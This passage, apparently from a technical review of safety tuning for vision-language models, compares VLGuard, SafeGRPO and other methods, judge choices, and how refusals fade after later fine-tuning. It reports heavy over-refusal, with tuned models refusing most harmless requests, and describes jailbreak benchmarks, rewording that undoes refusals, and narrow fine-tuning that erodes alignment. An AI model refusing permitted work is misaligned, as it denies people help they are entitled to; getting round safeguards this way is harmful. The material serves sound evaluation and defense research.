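The largest losses occur in models trained to reason before they answer. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking on VLGuard and on Think-in-Safety, and compared the results with their own reinforcement learning method, also called SafeGRPO. The table gives results for the 8B model in percent. The last column shows over-refusal, where lower is better, and the others show capability.

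| Training | ScienceQA | IconQA | MathVista | MM-Vet | POPE | Average | MOSSBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 87.7 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 87.4 | 78.0 | 21.0 |
| VLGuard | 5.6 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 30.9 | 19.2 | 16.9 | 95.0 |
| Think-in-Safety | 39.5 | 49.5 | 58.9 | 49.0 | 63.2 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 93.3 | 86.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 88.2 | 78.8 | 20.0 |

The 4B model did about as badly as the 8B model after VLGuard training. Its average capability score fell from 76.3% to 16.6%, and it refused 98.3% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, up from 27.0%. The safety benefit was modest because both models were already fairly safe. On three sets of image-based attacks, GPT-4o mini rated the safety of the 8B model's replies at 89.3 out of 100 before training and 97.0 afterwards.

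As with the MME collapse described earlier, lost knowledge alone can't explain such low capability scores. Guessing would score about 50% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, but the VLGuard-trained model scored 19.2%. Rong and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the model no longer following the tests' required answer format and partly to overfitting on safety data. Because the model refuses 95% of harmless but risky-looking requests, it may also have refused many test questions.

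The training was also more intensive than the original recipe. Rong and colleagues made three passes over the data with a batch size of 8 and do not mention using any ordinary data. If 8 is the total across all GPUs, VLGuard's 3,000 pairs would give about 1,100 weight updates, compared with about 190 in the original post-hoc run. VLGuard's answers also contain no reasoning, so they train a reasoning model to skip the reasoning it depends on.

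Ding and colleagues removed that last problem and still found a large loss. They used MiMo-VL-7B-RL, another reasoning model, and had a model write a reasoning passage to go before each VLGuard answer. After this training, MiMo's scores on MMStar, MMMU and MMT-Bench fell by 18 to 21 points. When reasoned answers replaced the stock refusals, the scores fell by only 3 to 4 points. Accuracy on harmless MSSBench requests was 78.7% with stock refusals and 97.7% with reasoned answers, while accuracy on dangerous ones was similar, at 30.3% and 28.7%. With reasoned answers, this model was better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, as well as more willing to answer.

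Reasoning in the training data isn't enough by itself, as the results for Think-in-Safety's reasoned answers show. SafeGRPO avoided the loss by rewarding the model for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. For each prompt, the model writes eight replies. In each one it describes the image, labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and then answers or refuses. The reward for a reply is

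$$R = I_{format} \times (0.5\,R_{tag} + 0.5\,R_{behavior})$$

$I_{format}$ is 1 if the reply follows the required structure and 0 otherwise. $R_{tag}$ is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. Otherwise it is 0.5, plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is right. $R_{behavior}$ is 1 only if the combination label is right and the model acts on it, by refusing an unsafe request or answering a safe one. A needless refusal therefore loses at least half of the reward, and a reply in the wrong format loses all of it. Training makes replies more likely if they score above their group's average, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original.

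SafeGRPO's roughly 3,000 training pairs come partly from VLGuard, so VLGuard's images and requests can be used without these losses. The experiment doesn't show whether the reinforcement learning, the new labels or the different mix of data prevented them. SafeGRPO is more complicated than either mixed or post-hoc fine-tuning, since the model has to generate and score many replies during training.

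### Newer models that lost little

Supervised fine-tuning can also preserve capability on newer models when the data include enough suitable harmless requests. With the full mixture that Shayegani and colleagues used for Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on ordinary pointing went from 65.5% to 65.4%. Refusals on MOSSBench, which tests harmless requests that look risky, rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. VisionReasoner-7B, a reasoning model trained in a similar way, gained 1.7 points on pointing, but its MOSSBench refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.0%. Even these careful recipes added about ten needless refusals per hundred MOSSBench requests.

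A system prompt can cause more needless refusals than fine-tuning. Shayegani and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-VL-8B a prompt that told it to refuse dangerous requests and let it return dummy coordinates when refusing. Averaged over several sets of harmless requests, over-refusal rose from 3.6% to 19.4%, compared with 6.8% after fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues measured capability after each stage of training on their much larger dataset, ContraSafe-VL. The table shows the average score on three tests, then the score on MathVision, a test of math problems with images. All scores are percentages.

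| Model | Average: original | Average: fine-tuned | Average: with preference training | MathVision: original | MathVision: fine-tuned | MathVision: with preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 17.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.8 | 55.5 | 57.6 | 38.5 | 36.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.3 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.3 |

The averages changed by less than 2 points, and Wu and colleagues report no significant loss. But Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the three models at mathematics, lost 5.4 points on MathVision after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training on ContraSafe-VL recovered most of that loss. With four other preference datasets at this stage, the score stayed between 44.5% and 49.4%. An average over easier questions can hide this kind of loss, so a difficult reasoning test is worth including when the model is strong.

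ContraSafe-VL is also designed to keep models from reacting just to the presence of an image. About 38% of its examples form pairs with identical text, in which one image makes the request safe and the other makes it unsafe. A model can't get both right by looking only at the text or by refusing every request that includes an image. When Wu and colleagues removed these pairs from the training data for Qwen2-VL-7B, the balance between safety and over-refusal got worse.

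Over-refusal rose and then partly fell as preference data increased. With 1,000 examples, Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe replies to 87.9% of harmful requests and refused 4.1% of harmless ones. These rates were 95.9% and 8.9% with 20,000 examples, and 96.9% and 6.3% with the full dataset.

VLGuard training does little harm to the performance of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 on familiar tests, provided that the training includes ordinary data. Training only on VLGuard's stock refusals does harm recent models, most clearly reasoning models. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Rong and colleagues report results for a newer model trained on the full post-hoc recipe, with stock refusals and 5,000 ordinary examples, so it is unclear how much of the damage ordinary data would prevent. Until someone tests this, developers using recent models should expect some needless refusals even from a careful recipe, and should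 measure them on harmless requests with images.

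## How to check that the restored refusals are real and last

A near-zero attack success rate after safety tuning can be misleading. The judge may miscount replies, the test may resemble the training data too closely, or later training may undo the refusals.

### Checking the judge

Phrase matching counts a reply as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase and as harmful if it doesn't. A reply that apologizes and then complies therefore counts as safe, while a warning, a safe alternative or nonsense counts as harmful if it lacks such a phrase. Llama Guard checks for harmful content instead, so it can classify a reply as safe even if it isn't a refusal. But it misses some kinds of harm, and it may flag a refusal that discusses the harm in detail.

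Zong and colleagues scored the same models with both judges. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. The tuned LLaVA models were trained with full fine-tuning.

| Model | XSTest unsafe half, phrase matching | XSTest unsafe half, Llama Guard | FigStep, phrase matching | FigStep, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 26.5 | 11.0 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
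| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mixed | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 10.0 | 1.0 | 92.9 | 88.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 16.5 | 6.5 | 93.6 | 78.5 |

Phrase matching and Llama Guard mostly give similar results on FigStep but not on XSTest, where Llama Guard found fewer than half as many failures in every untuned model. The choice of judge can also change which procedure looks safer. On the 200 unsafe prompts, phrase matching counted 8 failures for the mixed 7B model and 12 for the post-hoc model, while Llama Guard counted 16 for the mixed model and 8 for the post-hoc model.

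The mixed model's figures also show that Llama Guard flagged at least eight replies that contained a refusal phrase. This disagreement is larger for Vicuna-7B under the suffix attack, where Llama Guard's rate is more than 11 points higher, so at least one reply in nine must have contained a refusal phrase and still been flagged as harmful. Someone would have to read those replies to tell which judge was right.

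Wang and colleagues got lower attack success rates with the classifier Llama Guard 3 than with phrase matching, because Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged replies about health, finance or government decisions. They chose phrase matching, reasoning that the test prompts are harmful by design, so any reply without a refusal must be harmful. They concede that phrase matching may exaggerate attack success. Their reasoning is weakest for health questions, which many developers would want a model to answer.

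Results from different papers can differ even more. Zong and colleagues measured a 92.9% success rate for FigStep against the untuned LLaVA-1.5-13B using phrase matching, while Ding and colleagues measured 50.0% using Llama Guard 3. Switching from phrase matching to a classifier doesn't explain most of this gap, because Zong and colleagues also got 88.1% with an older version of Llama Guard. The newer classifier may have missed harmful financial advice, one of FigStep's topics, or the two teams may have run the model differently. In both papers the rate fell to zero after mixed and post-hoc training, so they agree on the tuned models but not on the size of the improvement. A developer should measure that improvement with one judge and one setup.

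Whether safety training appears to help at all can depend on how replies are scored. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared text-only replies to AdvBench from a model without safety training and one trained on fixed refusals. Llama Guard 3 labeled 92.5% of replies unsafe for the first model and 44.6% for the second. The share of replies with usable harmful detail fell only from 27.5% to 23.5%, and the average score on StrongREJECT, a published rubric for scoring harmful answers, rose slightly from 0.261 to 0.290. The model without safety training may have complied often but badly, and a classifier would rate such replies as much more harmful than a rubric that measures how useful the answer is.

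A language model with detailed instructions can also act as judge, but its decisions need checking too. Deng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a note on the hazard in each test conversation and compared its decisions with human ones on 300 conversations. The model agreed with the humans on safety in 89.7% of cases and on helpfulness in 88.0%. That is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models that differ by a few points.

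### Testing beyond the training data

A near-zero score on VLGuard's own test set is weak evidence about other harms, because Zong and colleagues built that set the same way as the training data. They kept the source collections' training and test splits, so the images should be new to the model. But the requests are similar even in length, with harmful instructions about safe images averaging 13.6 words in training and 14.1 in testing.

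Even an outside test can be too easy. Ding and colleagues' VLGuard-trained LLaVA models resisted every FigStep attack but mishandled most of MSSBench's dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues showed that small changes in wording can undo refusals, whether the safety examples were mixed in or added afterwards. A test set should therefore include several phrasings of the same harmful request.

The test should also cover every kind of output the product offers. Before safety tuning, the Qwen3-VL-8B model that Shayegani and colleagues tested refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when it had to answer in writing, but only 9.7% when it had to mark something in the image. On a second set, about social bias, the rates were 88.8% and 15.0%. A developer who tested only written answers would have thought this model fairly safe. After training on both kinds of output, it refused more than 92%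 of requests in all four cases.

### Everyday conversations

DailySafe, a test by Deng and colleagues, differs much more from VLGuard. It uses everyday conversations in which danger emerges gradually. Each conversation has three or four messages from a user who never intends harm, and a single piece of unsafe advice counts as a failure.

The team tested 16 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol handled more than 92% of the conversations safely, so the task is feasible. The best open-weight model, Kimi-K3, handled 72% safely. Qwen3.8-27B handled 42% safely, and the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B handled only 3% and 6%.

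Deng and colleagues then tried five safety methods on the two Qwen3-VL-8B models, but not on the other 14. Besides VLGuard, they used Think-in-Safety, SafeGRPO and MIS, the two-image dataset behind MIRage. The fifth method, EchoSafe, gives the model safety notes saved from earlier conversations and involves no training. The table shows the percentage of conversations each model handled safely and helpfully, averaged over three runs.

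| Method | Instruct, safe | Instruct, helpful | Thinking, safe | Thinking, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| VLGuard | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| MIS | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| SafeGRPO | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Think-in-Safety | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| EchoSafe | 7.9 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 10.4 |

After VLGuard training, the Instruct model had only about two fewer safe conversations, a drop too small to mean much given the judge's error rate. The Thinking model's drop, from 12 safe conversations to about 2, is harder to dismiss. The full post-hoc recipe, which includes ordinary data, might reduce safety less.

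The MIS result is more surprising, because MIRage did well on MSSBench. Evidently, a model that recognizes a danger in one request can still miss one that builds up over several messages. No method brought either model above 13%, so a developer who needs this ability would probably do better to start from a stronger model.

Deng and colleagues also looked for the cause of the low scores. Combining all the messages and images into one request barely changed the results for the two Qwen3-VL-8B models, so the multi-turn format was not the main problem. Replacing each image with a written description raised the scores of 14 of the 16 models, but the two 8B models stayed below 10%. They seem to have trouble reasoning about everyday hazards even when the evidence is in text. Comparing a tuned model's scores with images and with written descriptions can show whether it needs better vision or better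 judgment.

Another of their experiments is a good way to check whether a model's caution is selective. The team took 60 of the conversations and changed one earlier fact to remove the danger, but kept the final request and the images the same. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 meters of clearance and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 meters tall. GPT-6 Sol advised going ahead in 17.2% of the dangerous versions and 85.0% of the safe ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 3.3% and 73.3%. A model that refused anything worrying would have similar rates in both versions. The team did not run this experiment on any VLGuard-trained model.

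### Refusals after further training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model again for a particular job. Visual instruction tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals, so later training is likely to weaken restored ones too. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from text-only models.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only Llama-2-7B base model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look risky. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on one of three harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, an average of 66.0% of attacks succeeded across three sets of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

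The most reliable remedy they tested was to replay some of the safety data during the later training. Their version stores harmful prompts together with the safe model's output scores for them, then penalizes the new model for moving away from those scores. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{task}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\right]$$

$L_{task}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $B$ is the stored safety data, $z$ is the safe model's scores for prompt $x$, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the old behavior counts. The stored set was 5% the size of the task data, or 250 examples for mathematics. The table shows results with and without replay, in percent.

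| Later task | Attack success, no replay | Attack success, replay | Task score, no replay | Task score, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.0 | 0.5 | 24.8 | 22.0 |
| Movie review sentiment | 6.2 | 0.7 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Python code | 46.4 | 0.5 | 20.7 | 18.9 |

Replay kept attack success below 1% on every task and lowered task performance by 1 to 3 points. Without replay, the damage varied so much by task that a developer can't assume a harmless dataset is safe to train on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on the same mathematics problems, in text-only tests of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

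A developer may not need the stored scores. In a harder experiment, Alssum and colleagues made 10% of the mathematics data harmful. Attack success was 76.7% without protection, 5.8% when they simply mixed safety examples into the task data, and 2.3% with replay. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success with replay only to 3.5%.

Replay also increased over-refusal. In the same experiment, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked risky, compared with 1.3% without protection. The stored examples were all refusals, so adding some borderline harmless requests might reduce over-refusal, as it did in the visual grounding experiments.

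The wording of the safety answers may also affect how well they last. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues trained three text-only base models on 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones. One version learned fixed refusal sentences, and another learned answers that explained what was wrong with each request. They then trained both versions on 10,000 more harmless examples. The next table gives the percentage of AdvBench replies that a model judge rated harmful before and after the second round of training.

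| Model | Fixed refusals, before → after | Specific answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

The models trained on specific answers ended up safer than those trained on fixed refusals in all three cases, but they also started safer. Both groups lost much of their safety during the later training, and only Llama-3-8B clearly lost less with specific answers. Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points with specific answers and 26 with fixed refusals. The results therefore support specific answers as better safety data, but only weakly support the claim that their effect lasts longer.

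Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal is easy to learn and overwrite because it is a narrow pattern with little connection to the request. At the start of training, fixed refusals produced gradients in the output layer about eight times as large as those from specific answers, and an arbitrary fixed sentence produced gradients almost as large as the refusals did. VLGuard's refusals include explanations but usually start with a stock apology, so they probably fall between fixed refusals and specific answers.

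A good score immediately after training doesn't guarantee that the refusals will last. In the same paper, preference training reduced a Mistral chat model's rate of harmful replies to 0.06%, but the rate was 75.4% after the later training on harmless data. For Vicuna-7B, it rose from 7.6% to 48.5%.

The main vision-language evidence comes from Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026). They used LoRA to train Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples of racist answers about photographs of faces. A judge model then rated its replies to unrelated, ordinary questions from 0 (aligned) to 100 (severely misaligned), and the worst of three replies set each score. The average was 70.7 for questions with images and 41.2 for text-only questions. Later training on about 2,000 safe examples from another area reduced the image score only to 40.8.

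This experiment used deliberately harmful data, so it doesn't show what ordinary later training would do. Gemma3-4B's safety training also came from its developer, not from VLGuard. The gap between the image and text scores is the more useful finding. With the smallest LoRA matrices, the text-only score was 1.2, close to normal, while the image score was 39.1, so testing only with text would have missed nearly all of the damage. The damage may have appeared mainly with images because all the harmful examples contained them.

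No study appears to have tested whether refusals last longer when they are mixed into instruction tuning or when they are added afterwards. A model trained on the mixture learns its refusals among hundreds of thousands of ordinary answers, so further training on ordinary answers might disturb them less. A model given refusals afterwards is trained on each one several times at the end, which might make its refusals more lasting or only more superficial. LoRA versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained both ways are already public, so a researcher could test this with fairly little compute by fine-tuning each on the same harmless image data and comparing their refusals every few hundred updates.

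### A checklist

The tests should cover harmful and harmless requests, both with images and in text alone. These are reasonable starting points:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look risky |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | AdvBench with suffix, WildJailbreak, unsafe half of XSTest | safe half of XSTest |
| With an image | FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, dangerous half of MSSBench | MOSSBench, harmless half of MSSBench |

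1. Run all four groups on the model before and after safety tuning, with the same prompts and settings.
2. Score the replies with both phrase matching and a classifier, and read the ones on which they disagree.
3. Reword some of the harmful requests, and try every output format the product offers.
4. Add a few multi-turn conversations from the intended use, each with a matching version in which the danger is gone.
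5. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless data like the data it will probably meet later, then repeat all the tests.
6. If refusals fade, mix safety examples into the later training, starting at about 5% of the task data, and check both harmful and harmless requests again.
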